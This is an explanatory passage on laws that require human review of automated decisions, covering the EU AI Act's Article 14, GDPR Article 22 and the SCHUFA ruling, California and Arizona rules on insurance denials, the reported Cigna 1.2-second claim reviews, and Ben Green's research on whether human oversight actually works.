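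These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 generally allows a human on the loop. A bank could let a system process loan applications while a trained employee monitors it, and the article sets no maximum number of applications per employee. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An agent that fixes the checkout page would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not prevent the shop from running it unattended.

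Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, another law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

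Under official guidance, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court went further and held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The lender's employee was present, but the ruling depended on how far the score determined the outcome.

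Some US states require a human decision on medical insurance claims. Since January 2025, California has let only a doctor or another qualified health professional deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI in the process, and the restriction doesn't stop software from approving care by itself. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials personally and use independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

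Under the California rule, an insurer could fully automate its approvals but would still need doctors for every refusal. Wrongly approving a scan costs the insurer some money, while wrongly refusing one may leave a patient without treatment. The rule therefore requires human review where mistakes do most harm to patients, rather than for every claim.

### Presence and performance

A legal requirement to have a person present does not show that the person improves the decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had signed denials of more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, after software flagged a mismatch between the treatment and the diagnosis. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to assess a patient's medical needs. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a way to speed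 up payment for routine treatments.

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people were generally unable to supervise algorithms as the policies expected, and that their presence could make a flawed system look acceptable and shift blame from the officials who chose it to the employee who approved its output. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it to justify using an algorithm.

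For medical claims, independent specialists could provide such evidence by judging a random sample of refusals made by software alone, by doctors alone, and by doctors who see the software's recommendation. If the doctors with software did no better than the software alone, the law would add cost without improving accuracy. That is a real possibility, because in experiments on human-AI teams, people with AI often did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than people alone.

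Lawmakers may want a person to decide even if software makes fewer mistakes. A patient can question a doctor who refuses treatment, and a medical board can discipline that doctor. Some people also think that nobody should lose medical care or a job without another person considering their case. These reasons justify a human review only if the reviewer actually considers the case.

California's restriction has no exception for software that proves more accurate than doctors. Better software could reduce the time a doctor needs for each refusal, but the insurer would still have to employ the doctor unless the state changes the law.
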